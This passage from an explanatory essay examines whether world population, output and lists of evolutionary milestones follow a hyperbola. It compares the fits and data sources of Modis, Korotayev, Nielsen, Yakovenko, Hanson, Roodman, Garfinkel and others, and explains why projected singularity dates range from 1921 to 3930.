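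A measure of complexity or innovation that doesn't rely on a list would be better still. Modis's complexity values don't qualify, because he derives them from the gaps between listed milestones. He assumes that all canonical milestones are equally important and defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The complexity each milestone adds is therefore a constant divided by that time, which makes it proportional to the milestone rate.

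Patent counts offer a partial test, because nobody has to decide which inventions are milestones. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto find that the number of US patents grew rapidly from 1800 until about 1860 and exponentially from then until 2020. On Korotayev's curve for Modis's list, by contrast, the annual growth of the milestone rate rises from about 0.8 percent in 1900 to 3.4 percent in 2000. The patent data show no such pattern and have no singularity date. This is only modest evidence against a general hyperbolic law, because the patents cover one country and two centuries, depend on patent law, and count a trivial gadget the same as the transistor.

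## Does the long-run record of population and output follow a hyperbola?

Population and output don't depend on which events someone considers milestones, so they should be a better test of hyperbolic growth than the lists of Modis and Panov. But nobody counted the world's population in 3000 BC or in 1500, so every long series consists mostly of estimates, and whether the early part looks hyperbolic depends heavily on the estimation method.

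### Where the numbers come from

The most widely used early population figures come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. According to *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), Kremer relied on it for the period after 10,000 BC, and so did Brad De Long, an economic historian who built a series for world output. Some early figures are based on censuses held in ancient China and Rome. McEvedy and Jones acknowledged that some of the others were guesses, writing that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often" (quoted in David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, 2020).

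Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, tried to trace the source of Kremer's early numbers. As far as he could tell, all the numbers for 10,000 to 400 BC, which is most of the time since farming began, come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

One alternative is the Dutch History Database of the Global Environment (HYDE). Our World in Data uses HYDE's estimates up to 1799, Gapminder's for 1800 to 1949, and United Nations figures after that. Yakovenko fitted his curves to this composite, with World Bank figures from 1960 onward.

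Angus Maddison's output estimates reach back to the year 1, with large gaps before 1500. De Long's series goes back a million years, but before 10,000 BC it depends on population estimates made in 1960 that Hanson calls speculations. Output figures for the distant past are mostly population figures multiplied by a subsistence income. Roodman's series starts in 10,000 BC with 4 million people living on $400 a year each (in 1990 prices), for a total output of $1.6 billion.

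Nielsen reports in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* that population estimates stay within 1.5 percent of their average after 1850 and within 10 percent between AD 400 and 1850, but differ from it by about 30 percent for AD 1. He considers the AD data exceptionally good. However, he notes that his two main compilations use virtually the same sources, so they would agree even if those sources were wrong. In the discussion under *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Garfinkel recalls that as late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 percent. Estimates of the world's population in the year 800 are probably no more accurate than that.

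Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, points out in his reply to Garfinkel that the apparent speed-up in population growth after AD 1 could disappear if the estimate for that date is wrong by a factor of 1.5. In Kremer's averages, the growth rate doubles from 0.037 percent a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1 to 0.073 percent a year between AD 1 and 1600. If 1.5 times as many people were alive in AD 1, the rates become about 0.041 and 0.048 percent. If twice as many were alive, they become 0.044 and 0.030 percent, so growth slows after AD 1. Estimates for AD 1 vary by 30 percent either way, so the highest are nearly twice the lowest.

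### Filling gaps with assumptions

Output figures have an additional problem, which is that the early ones are estimated from population. Before about 1500, income per person changed so little that one can estimate output from population alone, and economic historians have reasonable direct estimates for the past century or so. For the gap from roughly 1500 to 1850, Hanson (2000) explains, De Long used a simple Malthusian rule to estimate income per person from the population growth rate.

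This is a sensible way to get a number, but the result can't then test the Malthusian theory behind it. Anyone who found in De Long's series that population growth went along with income between 1500 and 1850 would only be rediscovering his rule. The gap also covers the centuries in which growth took off. And because any error in the population estimates carries over into output, the early output series is not independent evidence for the shape of the population series. (Johansen and Sornette used De Long's output figures too, as Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out.)

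Smooth interpolation causes similar trouble in population data. Suppose a compiler has rough figures for AD 1 and AD 1000 and fills in the centuries between by assuming steady growth. A chart then shows eleven points, but only two contain any information. The other nine will fit almost any smooth formula that passes near those two, so they raise R² without adding evidence. Christiano summarizes Garfinkel as arguing that much of the historical data is made up, often with the compiler's own model of population in mind.

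Because the population series consists of rough guesses for dates centuries apart, it couldn't show random fluctuations even if they were large. This undermines one of Nielsen's main arguments, which is that the data should show such fluctuations if population had ever stagnated, so their absence counts against stagnation.

### One hyperbola, three, or one since 1700

The simplest description is a single hyperbola. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (Nielsen, 2017) claims that population and output grew hyperbolically for two million years, until around 1950. For the AD era, Nielsen fits one hyperbola to each of Maddison's series. Dividing his constants gives a singularity date of about 2045 for population and 1979 for output. Nielsen says that both quantities remain close to their old hyperbolic paths, but output can't be close to its path, because that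 hyperbola became infinite decades ago.

Nielsen's 2015 paper was more complicated, fitting separate hyperbolas to 10,000 to 500 BC, AD 500 to 1200 and AD 1400 to 1950. Between the first two, annual growth fell from 0.25 to 0.07 percent. The second break, between 1200 and 1400, coincides with the Mongol conquests, famines in Europe and China, the Black Death and the fall of the Yuan dynasty. The death tolls he lists for these events total 89 million. The first hyperbola would have reached infinity around 103 BC, so on Nielsen's own account population growth has already departed from one hyperbola about four centuries before its singularity.

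Yakovenko finds that hyperbolic growth is recent. His equation for the long period before 1700 adds a hyperbolic term to an exponential one:

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

While population is small, the first term dominates and growth is nearly exponential. As population rises, the second term becomes dominant and growth approaches a hyperbola. Yakovenko puts T at 2,800 years, the time in which an exponentially growing population would multiply by 2.7. (The abstract gives 2,080, but only 2,800 agrees with his other numbers.) On this curve, growth is close to exponential until about 3000 BC and then speeds up so gradually that the singularity would come in 3130. In about 1693, population switches to a faster curve, which soon becomes a hyperbola with t* = 2030. At the switch, the number of people added per year quadruples. Yakovenko attributes this change to the start of the Industrial Revolution and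 the use of fossil fuels, whereas Nielsen insists that the Industrial Revolution had no effect on population growth.

The two researchers fit the same history very differently. The populations their formulas give show that their disagreement is largely about the data.

| Year | Nielsen's curves (millions) | Yakovenko's curves (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| 3000 BC | 16 | 49 |
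| 500 BC | 114 | 147 |
| AD 1400 | 350 | 456 |
| AD 1700 | 662 | about 590 |

Whether population growth before 500 BC looks hyperbolic or exponential depends largely on the population in 3000 BC, which nobody knows to within a factor of three. If it was 16 million, growth averaged 0.018 percent a year up to 3000 BC and 0.080 percent from then until 500 BC, a strong acceleration. If it was 49 million, the rates were 0.037 and 0.044 percent, which is close to exponential growth.

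The dispute about 1700 is similar. From 1400 to 1700, Nielsen's curve grows by 0.21 percent a year and Yakovenko's by less than 0.09 percent. One hyperbola can cover the whole period since 1400 if growth was already fast before 1700, but slow growth would require a break.

For the years after 2000, Yakovenko replaces the hyperbola with

N = C/√((t* − t)² + τ²)

where τ is 32 years. Far from 2030 this is almost the same as the hyperbola, and close to 2030 the extra term keeps the divisor from reaching zero. The fit is good up to 2023. But the formula depends only on the distance from 2030, so it has to peak in that year and then fall exactly as it rose, to about 5.8 billion in 2062. Nothing in it represents birth rates or the ages of the people now alive. World population has already passed the predicted maximum, so it is best to treat this part of the paper as a smooth curve through the recent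 slowdown and not as an explanation of it.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson doubts that one accelerating process runs through history. He models world output as a sequence of exponential growth modes, each with its own constant doubling time. Each new mode starts as a tiny part of the old economy and becomes visible in world totals only once it makes up a large share of them. For example, farming populations could have grown quickly for thousands of years while most people still hunted and gathered.

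The simplest version adds up four exponentials. Hanson's preferred version has three and combines them in pairs with the formula

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

where x is the old mode and y the new one. With a = 1 this is an ordinary sum. A larger value makes the switch sharper, and a value near 0 makes it very gradual. The best fit has a = 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry.

| Mode | Doubling time, preferred version | Largest from | Doubling time, simple sum | Largest from |
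|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| (unnamed) | | | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 15 years | 1903 |

Hanson finds the unnamed mode in the simple sum hard to interpret and suspects it is there only to make the industrial transition gradual enough.

Both versions have an average error of less than 2 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which becomes infinite in 2004. But the exponentials should fit better even if history was hyperbolic, because each version has eight adjustable constants and a hyperbola has two or three. Hanson also had only three population estimates for the hunting mode: 10,000 people two million years ago, half a million in 750,000 BC, and the atlas's 4 million in 10,000 BC. Going from 10,000 to 4 million takes 8.6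 doublings, or one every 230,000 years, which is the figure in the table.

Since Hanson wrote, world output has grown more slowly than his preferred version predicted. In that version, the old and new growth modes are equal in 2020, so the growth rate that year is the average of theirs, about 5.5 percent. By Roodman's figures, world output doubled from 2000 to 2019, growing by about 3.7 percent a year.

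A simple test gives some support to Hanson's gradual industrial transition. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looks for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having previously doubled in four times as many. An example would be a doubling in 1,000 years when no earlier doubling had taken 4,000 years or less. The paper finds one such jump between 4000 and 3000 BC, and most likely another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, but none during the Industrial Revolution. However, the data are worst for the millennia in which these jumps fall.

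### Roodman's model of history with luck in it

Most of these studies draw a smooth curve and treat the distance between the curve and the data as error. Roodman objects that a shock to a growing economy also changes its later growth. If a plague kills a third of the population, the next generation has fewer inventors, so progress slows. The gains from a lucky early invention compound in the same way. Kremer's regression allows for a random error in each interval but not for the way a shock during an interval affects growth in the rest of it. This matters especially when the intervals are uneven, as in Roodman's series, where the first two points are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine years apart.

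His answer is a stochastic model, meaning one that includes chance at every moment. It borrows its mathematics from finance, where researchers use similar equations for prices. If Y is world output, then

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

The first bracket is the predictable part. In it, sY^(1+B) is the feedback from output to growth, where B plays the same role as the exponent b in the first section, and δY allows for steady depreciation or growth from other causes. In the last term, dW is a random push at each instant, and σ sets how strong the pushes are.

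Roodman tested whether the extra mathematics in his method made its estimates more accurate than Kremer's. He generated 10,000 artificial histories with a known B and used each method to estimate it. Estimates from his method were typically off by 0.05, and those from Kremer's by about 0.14.

For actual output since 10,000 BC, he estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent, so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. The estimate is close to the B = 0.5 of Korotayev and Malkov's quadratic hyperbola and well below the B = 1 of a simple hyperbola.

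Roodman then ran the fitted model forward many times, starting from output of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC. In one of the first twenty runs, output exploded by 3000 BC, while in others it still hadn't exploded by AD 5000. The median explosion year was 1527. Starting from the actual output of 2019 moved the median to 2047, with a 95 percent confidence range for that median of 2031 to 2063. The probability that output never explodes came out at about 1 in 10⁶⁹, although Roodman had hoped that adding chance would make infinite output merely possible, not inevitable.

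Numbers that extreme are more a product of the equation than a description of the world. The 16-year range covers only the imprecision in estimating the median year from the data. It doesn't account for luck, which could make output explode earlier or later than the median year even if the model is right, or for the possibility that the equation is wrong.

He also tested the equation, and it did poorly. For each of 14 dates from 1600 onward, he fitted the model only to earlier data and checked where the actual figure fell among the simulated ones. If the model is right, these positions should be scattered evenly from bottom to top. But output in 1820 was higher than in 95 percent of the simulations based on data up to 1700, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. The chance of any three given points all landing above the 90th percentile should be one in a thousand.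 The four points since 1990 are all low. Output grew faster in the nineteenth century than earlier data implied, and more slowly in recent decades.

Roodman's trend line passes close to actual output in 2019, but it is rising by more than 6 percent a year at that point, whereas the world economy had grown by about 3.7 percent a year since 2000. If growth had depended on output as the line implies, it should have sped up over those years.

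Roodman argues that the equation is more than curve-fitting because it is a special case of standard growth models. Those models produce steady growth only if the modeler assumes it, usually by having technology improve at a fixed rate. If technology instead depends on investment, as capital does, growth reinforces itself. In his example, an economy starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Doubling all four inputs quadruples output, since twice the resources are used twice as well. The larger output then allows four times as much new investment, which triples every input and raises output from 4 to 36.

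This is a good reason not to dismiss acceleration, but it doesn't support B = 0.55 in particular. Roodman derives a formula that links B to the productivity of research, and a B of 0.55 implies that research gets slightly easier as technology advances. His reworking of American data for 1930 to 2015 suggests that it gets much harder, which in the same formula gives a B of only about 0.15. If growth starts at 3.7 percent a year, the singularity would then be about 180 years away, compared with about 50 for B = 0.55.

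### Garfinkel's objection and the replies

Roodman's model predicted nineteenth-century growth poorly, which suggests a simpler story in which growth was slow for thousands of years and then jumped once. Garfinkel argues that this story fits the evidence at least as well as a long-standing hyperbola. Everyone agrees that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he finds almost no evidence that this continued an older trend.

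When Garfinkel regressed population growth on population size using data up to 1700, he got a feedback exponent between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes 0, which corresponds to exponential growth, but excludes 1, which corresponds to a pure hyperbola. He puts little weight on this result because he considers the data too poor to support it or its opposite.

Garfinkel puts more weight on archaeology, where researchers use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains to roughly estimate how many people lived in each period. Several regions show a burst of growth around the time intensive farming began, which looks more like a jump than a steady acceleration. Christiano doesn't trust these counts, because a change in how people live also changes what they leave behind. He also suspects that researchers may date the start of "intensive" farming by the burst itself. Garfinkel concedes that there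 is about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for this question.

There are also historical reasons to expect a jump. Before industry, nearly all energy came from plants and muscles, goods and news moved at the speed of wind and animals, and organized research hardly existed. The arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas, more or less a one-time event, probably contributed to population growth after 1500. Christiano replied that a long list of causes is a reason to expect gradual change, unless something made them all happen together. Garfinkel thinks they did happen together, over a few centuries, though he admits the explanations for this aren't fully satisfying.

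Christiano's main reply is that a model with three exponentials has more constants to adjust than a hyperbola, so a good fit is less impressive. He adds that the model fits the period after 1500, the only one with decent data, very badly. These are fair objections to Hanson's exact equations, but they are weaker against Garfinkel, who doesn't expect growth during a messy transition to follow any neat formula.

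Christiano also objected to the regression. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times. Nobody believes it grew that much, so growth must have accelerated at some point. But he accepted that this argument depends on the estimate for AD 1, and that without that estimate there is very little evidence of acceleration between the start of farming and 1500.

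Roodman objected that Garfinkel mostly tests whether the growth rate was proportional to size (B = 1), when any B above zero produces a singularity. Rejecting Kremer's exact hyperbola therefore doesn't rule out superexponential growth. Roodman agreed that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, and even that the episodes may all be in the past, but he said that episodic growth doesn't rule out an explosion. In Hanson's extrapolation, output doubles every week or two in the next growth mode, and a few more such modes in quick succession would amount to a singularity.

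By the end of the debate, the participants disagreed less than their opening statements suggest. Garfinkel considers the single jump about as plausible as a noisy hyperbola. Christiano's view of whether historical growth points to an explosion soon is "maybe, maybe not". Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, written with this debate in mind, calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

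### What survives the poor data

Population growth over the whole of human history was superexponential, and no plausible error in the estimates could turn it into exponential growth at a single rate. Growth before farming must have been extremely slow. If population had grown by even 0.01 percent a year from 200,000 BC to reach 4 million in 10,000 BC, it would have started with less than one person. From 10,000 BC to 1500, population grew by about 0.04 percent a year on average, or 0.06 percent if the figure for 10,000 BC is ten times too high. In the 1960s the rate reached about 2 percent.

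The later slowdown of population growth is just as well established, because governments were counting people by then. The acceleration between 1700 and the mid-twentieth century is equally well established, though its exact shape is less certain before 1800.

The evidence doesn't establish whether growth sped up steadily between the start of farming and 1500 or stayed roughly constant apart from long setbacks. A hyperbola from 10,000 BC, Hanson's farming mode and Yakovenko's slow early curve all fit the evidence for that period. The value of B is also uncertain.

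Yakovenko's date of 2030 doesn't rely on the worst data, because he fits his final hyperbola only to the years after 1700. But if Garfinkel is right, the growth rate was rising from one level to a higher one over those three centuries. A hyperbola can closely fit such a rise while it lasts, and the date at which the fitted curve becomes infinite would then be meaningless.

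## How much does the projected date depend on the data and the method?

Published singularity dates range from 1921 to 3930, although most fall between 1980 and 2085. Researchers using the same list of milestones or the same population history have still reached dates decades apart, because they ended the data in different years or fitted the curve differently.

### A century of dates

The oldest of these dates comes from the American historian Henry Adams, who divided the history of thought into phases. In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, Adams (1909) supposed that each phase lasts the square root of the number of years in the previous one. He gave the mechanical phase 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The electric phase would then last about 17 years and the "ethereal" phase about four, so thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. He added that if the mechanical phase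 lasted another hundred years, the end would come in about 2025 (the square root of 400 is 20, and the square root of 20 is about 4.5).

The apparent close match with the dates in the 2020s depends on Adams's choice of years as the unit, because he took the square root of a length of time. His 300 years led to 1921, but they would have led to 1978 if he had counted in decades and to 1905 if he had counted in months.

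Sergey Grinchenko, a Russian specialist in cybernetics, also uses a fixed rule. *Exploring the Human History* (Grinchenko, 2024) describes stages of information technology that begin 28.2 million, 1.86 million, 123,000 and 8,100 years ago, and then in about 1446, 1946, 1979 and 1981. Each start is about 15.15 times closer to 1981 than the one before. He doesn't call 1981 a singularity in this paper, but any further stages would also begin that year. He takes the ratio from research on biological growth. The dates fit the ratio so exactly that he seems to have calculated them from it, in which case they can't be evidence for it.

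Alexander Panov's date of 2004 at least comes from a fit to data. Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, gives it a margin of 15 years either way. He writes that one could safely change the age of any milestone by up to 30 percent, and that the formula is no basis for serious predictions of the far future. The latest date, AD 3930, comes from *Global Society as Singularity and Point*, in which social transformations occur every 1,893 years, without acceleration, and the eighth is a "global singularity".

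The table lists these dates and those from earlier sections. It also includes several from *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, and from *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, by Alessandro Bellina, Giordano De Marzo and Vittorio Loreto.

| Source | Variable | Data period | Method | Date | Stated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
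| Adams | Phases of thought | to 1900 | Square roots | 1921 or 2025 | – |
| Nielsen | Output | AD era | Hyperbola | 1979 | – |
| Grinchenko | Stages of information technology | 428 million years ago to 1981 | Fixed ratio of 15.15 | 1981 | – |
| Panov | Panov's list | 4 billion years ago to 1950 | Fitted ratio of 2.67 | 2004 | ±15 |
| Korotayev and Malkov | Output | 1–1973 | Quadratic hyperbola | 2005 | – |
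| Korotayev and Malkov | Population | 1–1973 | Hyperbola | 2014 | – |
| Bellina and colleagues | Panov's list | 4 billion years ago to 1991 | Hyperbola through the last rate | 2016 | ±3 |
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population | 1–1958 | Near-hyperbola | 2026.87 | ±5.5 |
| Korotayev | Panov's list | 4 billion years ago to 1991 | Log-log line | 2027 | – |
| Korotayev | Modis's list | 10 billion years ago to 1995 | Log-log line | 2029 | – |
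| Yakovenko | Population | 1700–2000 | Straight line through 1/N | 2030 | – |
| Nielsen | Population | 1400–1950 | Hyperbola | 2037 | – |
| Schmidhuber | His own list | last 41,000 years | Repeated halving | about 2040 | – |
| Nielsen | Population | AD era | Hyperbola | 2045 | – |
| Roodman | Output | 10,000 BC to 2019 | Growth model with random shocks | 2047 (median) | 2031–2063 |
| Bellina and colleagues | Output | 700–2018 | Quadratic hyperbola through 2018 | 2048 | ±0.4 |
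| Johansen and Sornette | Population, output, share prices | 0–2000 | Power law with oscillations | 2052 | ±10 |
| Bellina and colleagues | Modis's list | 10 billion years ago to the last entry | Hyperbola through the last rate | 2058 | ±18 |
| Johansen and Sornette | Population | 0–1998 | Power law | 2078 | – |
| Bellina and colleagues | Population | 1000–2020 | Hyperbola through 2020 | 2084 | ±0.6 |
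| *Global Society as Singularity and Point* | Social transformations | – | Even spacing | 3930 | – |

(Nielsen's dates follow from the constants of his curves.) Panov's list alone gives 2004, 2016 or 2027, and world population gives dates from 2014 to 2084. The stated errors don't cover these differences, because they measure how precisely the data determine the date once the researcher has chosen a formula, a period and a fitting method.

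### Why the last few points fix the date

A hyperbola depends on the time left before t*, and for most of history that hardly changes when t* moves by a few decades. Suppose the singularity in Modis's list is in 2059 instead of 2029:

| Milestone | Years before 2029 | Years before 2059 | Increase | How closely the milestone fixes t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 11,029 | 11,059 | 0.3% | ±2,200 years |
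| Renaissance | 568 | 598 | 5% | ±114 years |
| Industrial revolution (1775) | 254 | 284 | 12% | ±51 years |
| Modern physics, radio, cars (1900) | 129 | 159 | 23% | ±26 years |
| DNA structure, transistor (1950) | 79 | 109 | 38% | ±16 years |

The last column uses the typical 20 percent difference between Modis's milestone rates and the fitted curve. A 20 percent error in the rate for 1950 changes the implied time left by about 20 percent of 79 years, or 16 years. The same error in the rate for the start of farming changes it by more than 2,000 years.

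Even if the curve's other two constants were known exactly, the date estimated from all the milestones would have a standard error of about 13 years. Two standard errors either way covers roughly 2003 to 2055, which includes most of the dates in the big table. About two-thirds of the information about the date comes from the 45-year gap between the entries for 1950 and 1995. The milestones from the billions of years before that help to fix the exponent but have almost no influence on the date.

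The date projected from Panov's list depends even more on the last gap between events. The list in his English paper ends with the information revolution of 1950, so it has no later event from which to calculate a rate for 1950. Korotayev takes one more event from the Russian version, the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991, and uses it only to calculate that rate. If the collapse had come ten years later and the other constants were unchanged, the best-fitting date would be about 2043 instead of 2027.

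### Milestones as recombination

Bellina and colleagues refitted both lists as part of an attempt to explain hyperbolic growth. They start from the biologist Stuart Kauffman's theory of the adjacent possible, in which new things are combinations of existing ones. Counting single elements, M elements can form 2^M − 1 combinations, so three can form 7 and ten can form 1,023.

Most combinations are useless, and large ones are especially unlikely to work. The model therefore gives a combination of i elements a weight of pⁱ, where p is between 0 and 1. (The paper writes α for p.) Adding up the weights of all possible combinations gives (1 + p)^M − 1, so once there are more than a few elements the rate of new milestones is approximately

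dM/dt = ν(1 + p)^M

where M is the number of milestones so far and ν sets the time scale. Each new milestone multiplies the rate by 1 + p. If y is the milestone rate and β stands for ln(1 + p), differentiating once more gives dy/dt = βy². This is the hyperbolic equation again, applied to the rate, and its solution is

y = (1/β)/(t* − t)

The fitted value of p is 0.67 for Modis's list and 0.84 for Panov's. The numerator, 1/β, is then 1.95 and 1.64, not far from Korotayev's 2.05 and 1.89.

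The derivation is neat but hard to take literally, because the elements that recombine are the milestones themselves, so the ingredients of the Internet would include the origin of the Milky Way and the first dinosaurs. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto say they know of no specific mechanism behind these transitions and therefore allow every combination. Any other process that multiplied the rate by a constant factor at each milestone would give the same curve, and so would a list whose compiler spaced events evenly on a logarithmic scale.

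For population, the model counts only combinations of two people. The number of possible pairs is N(N − 1)/2, which is close to N²/2 when N is large, so growth proportional to the number of pairs gives the usual hyperbola. The researchers interpret the pairs as reproduction. But people don't each have twice as many children when there are twice as many possible partners, and shared inventions are a more convincing explanation. The researchers also choose separately for each dataset which combinations to count, so the model's fit to several curves is weak evidence that recombination produced them.

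### What went into the refits

The refitted date for Modis's list, 2058 ± 18, looks like a serious disagreement with Korotayev's 2029. However, 20 of the 29 years come from a mix-up over the calendar. Bellina and colleagues count Modis's dates back from 2020, whereas Modis counted from 2000, as Korotayev points out. On Modis's own calendar their fit gives about 2038, which is well within the error. (Korotayev suspects that Modis dated a few milestones from a slightly earlier year still.)

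The mix-up doesn't affect Panov's list, for which they get 2016 ± 3. They use the same 20 events as Korotayev, so the 11-year difference from 2027 comes from the method. They require the curve to pass exactly through the last milestone rate, which makes the date a simple calculation:

t* = start of the last gap + length of the last gap/β

For Panov's list, the projected date of the singularity is 1950 + 40/0.608, or 2016. Each extra year in the last gap between events moves that date by more than a year and a half. For Modis's list, the date would move by nearly two years.

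The population date, 2084, has a stated error of 0.6 years, but the curve behind it fits the data badly. The curve has to pass through the actual population in 2020, when growth had been slowing for half a century. As a result, it puts the population at 2.7 billion in 1900 and 4.0 billion in 1960, compared with estimates of 1.6 and 3.0 billion. It also projects growth of about 120 million people a year after 2020. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto say this aligns with the recorded figure, but the figure they give is much lower, at 75 million.

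The agreement between their output date of 2048 and Roodman's 2047 doesn't mean much. A quadratic hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2048 has to be growing by about 7 percent a year in 2018. The paper gets about half that, close to the actual 3 percent, only because it drops a factor of 2 in solving the equation. The data are doubtful too. The paper gives world output in 2018 as about 3.4 million, in billions of dollars, which is roughly 30 times its real size. If the unit is plain dollars instead, the figure works out at about $20,000 for each of the 169 countries in the database, a plausible average income. This suggests that the researchers added up each country's income per person instead of its total output.

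Their argument that a model with discrete steps has no singularity is stronger, but it requires steps of a fixed length, such as a year, and their own example doesn't use them. Starting from Modis's last entry (2015 on their calendar), they calculate that the next milestone should come in 2045 and the one after it in 2065. They conclude that the discrete model has passed safely beyond the singularity of 2058. But each step in this calculation is the gap between two milestones, and each gap is about two-thirds as long as the one before. Gaps of 30, 20, 13 and 9 years, and so on, add up to only 88 years, so infinitely many milestones would still occur before about 2103. The rule also doesn't fit Modis's list, in which the gaps have on average shrunk by more than half each time.

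### Trading the exponent against the date

The date is also uncertain because a curve with a larger exponent and a later singularity can look much like one with a smaller exponent and an earlier singularity. If N = C/(t* − t)^M, the growth rate at any moment is M divided by the years left until the singularity at t*. A population growing by 2 percent a year therefore has 50 years left if M is 1, and 95 years if M is 1.9.

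Johansen and Sornette fitted population, output and stock-market data and found many combinations of exponent and date whose errors differed by at most a few percent, too little to choose between them. When they left both the exponent and the date free, population data up to 1998 gave a date of 2078 and an exponent of 1.9. The Dow Jones index gave 2068 and the Standard & Poor's index gave 2067. They also fixed the date in advance at 2030, 2040 and 2050, and all three population curves reproduced the recent acceleration. A later date improved the fit to recent population but worsened the fit to the early centuries.

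To narrow the range, Johansen and Sornette added oscillations to the model, with each wave shorter than the last by a constant factor as the singularity date t* approaches. Their final estimate is 2052 ± 10. The timing of the waves is meant to give extra information about the date, but the waves also add constants to the model, which would improve the fit whether or not the waves were real.

They take the shared date for population and the economy as a sign that the two drive each other. However, they fit the power law to population itself but to the logarithm of output. An output curve of that kind rises far faster than a hyperbola as the date approaches, so the matching dates come from different formulas.

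### Where the data end

According to the 1960 paper, Charlemagne could have predicted a date around 2026 with a margin of error of 300 years, and Napoleon with a margin of 30 years. Napoleon's range would therefore have been roughly 1997 to 2057. On this account, later data make the estimate of the same date more precise. Bellina and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that the date depends on where the data end, but they misread the margins as the time remaining until the singularity, 300 years from Charlemagne's time and 30 from Napoleon's.

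The twentieth century didn't follow that pattern. Johansen and Sornette list the years in which world population reached each billion, and any two of those points determine a pure hyperbola. If population takes G years to grow from N billion to N + 1 billion, the hyperbola through those two points becomes infinite N × G years after the second.

| Population growth | Years | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|
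| 1 to 2 billion | 1804–1927 | 2050 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 1927–1960 | 2026 |
| 3 to 4 billion | 1960–1974 | 2016 |
| 4 to 5 billion | 1974–1987 | 2039 |
| 5 to 6 billion | 1987–1999 | 2059 |

In 1960, this calculation would have given 2026, the same year as the doomsday paper. It would have given 2016 in 1974 and 2059 in 1999. With the 2020 population of 7.79 billion and the increase of 75 million a year that Bellina and colleagues give for the following years, the date moves to about 2124. Since the 1970s, the projected date has moved later by more than one year for each year that has passed.

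This explains much of the spread in the population dates. Fits that stop in the 1950s mostly give dates from the 2020s to the 2040s, and the two fits that give 2078 and 2084 use data that include decades of slowing growth. Yakovenko's data run to 2000 and still give 2030, because he fits a straight line to 1/N. This reciprocal is largest when population is small, so the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries influence his line more than the recent slowdown does. For output, Korotayev and Malkov's date of 2005 comes from data that end in 1973, just after a quarter-century of unusually fast growth.

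### How many of the dates are independent?

Four of the fitted dates fall between 2026 and 2030. Two of them, from the 1960 paper and from Yakovenko, are fitted to the same population history, so they count as one. Korotayev's dates for the two milestone lists aren't much more independent, since both depend mainly on the gap after 1950 (41 years in one list and 45 in the other). For lists with the usual spacing, the constant C is between 1.5 and 2. Multiplying the gap by C and adding the result to 1950 puts the singularity between 2012 and 2040, so a date near 2027 is about what to expect from any such list compiled around 2000.

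That leaves two sources, population and milestones, which are themselves connected. Panov writes that the human events in his list follow the periods used by the historian Igor Diakonov and by Sergey Kapitsa, a physicist known for his work on hyperbolic population growth. Kapitsa had already proposed that successive periods of human history shrink by a factor of 2.5 to 3. Panov's fitted factor is 2.67, so part of the agreement between his list and the population curve may come from the periods he adopted.

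The dates also agree more closely than the method's precision justifies. If population and Modis's milestones really did share a singularity in 2027, a fit to the milestones, with a standard error of 13 years, would land within two years of that date only about one time in eight. So even if both follow the same law, agreement this close is mostly luck.

The choice of fits also matters. The table has eight dates based at least partly on population, three for Panov's list and two for Modis's, so there are 48 ways to choose one of each. Only two of these combinations put all three dates within five years of each other. Both include 2027 and 2029, one with the 1960 date and the other with Yakovenko's. Some of the other fits are poor, so two in 48 isn't a probability, and Korotayev didn't search through the 48 combinations. He used one method for both lists and compared the results with a date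 that had been famous for decades. But his comparison leaves out his own work with Malkov, in which output gave 2005 and another set of population estimates gave 2014.

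## Does a singularity date signal an explosion or a slowdown?

Korotayev and others who work with milestone curves think the acceleration has to end, though they disagree about when it will end and what will follow. Korotayev calculated a singularity date of 2029 from one such curve. Taken literally, that curve implies that the next few years will bring more turning points than the last few billion years, but he does not expect this to happen.

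### Turning point, threshold or crisis

Korotayev argues mainly from population, which began to leave its hyperbola in the early 1970s, about half a century before the singularity date. World output left its own quadratic hyperbola at about the same time. He dates the turning point for both to 1973 and maintains that evolution on the planet as a whole has begun to slow down too. (He isn't entirely consistent about the timing, because he also describes the singularity date itself as the point after which the slowdown will begin.)

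David LePoire, who edited a book with Korotayev on the singularity, puts the turning point later. His paper *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* divides history into three phases by where information was stored, first in genes, then in brains, then in writing. These phases began roughly 5 billion, 5 million and 5,000 years ago. Each phase contains about six stages, each about a third as long as the one before.

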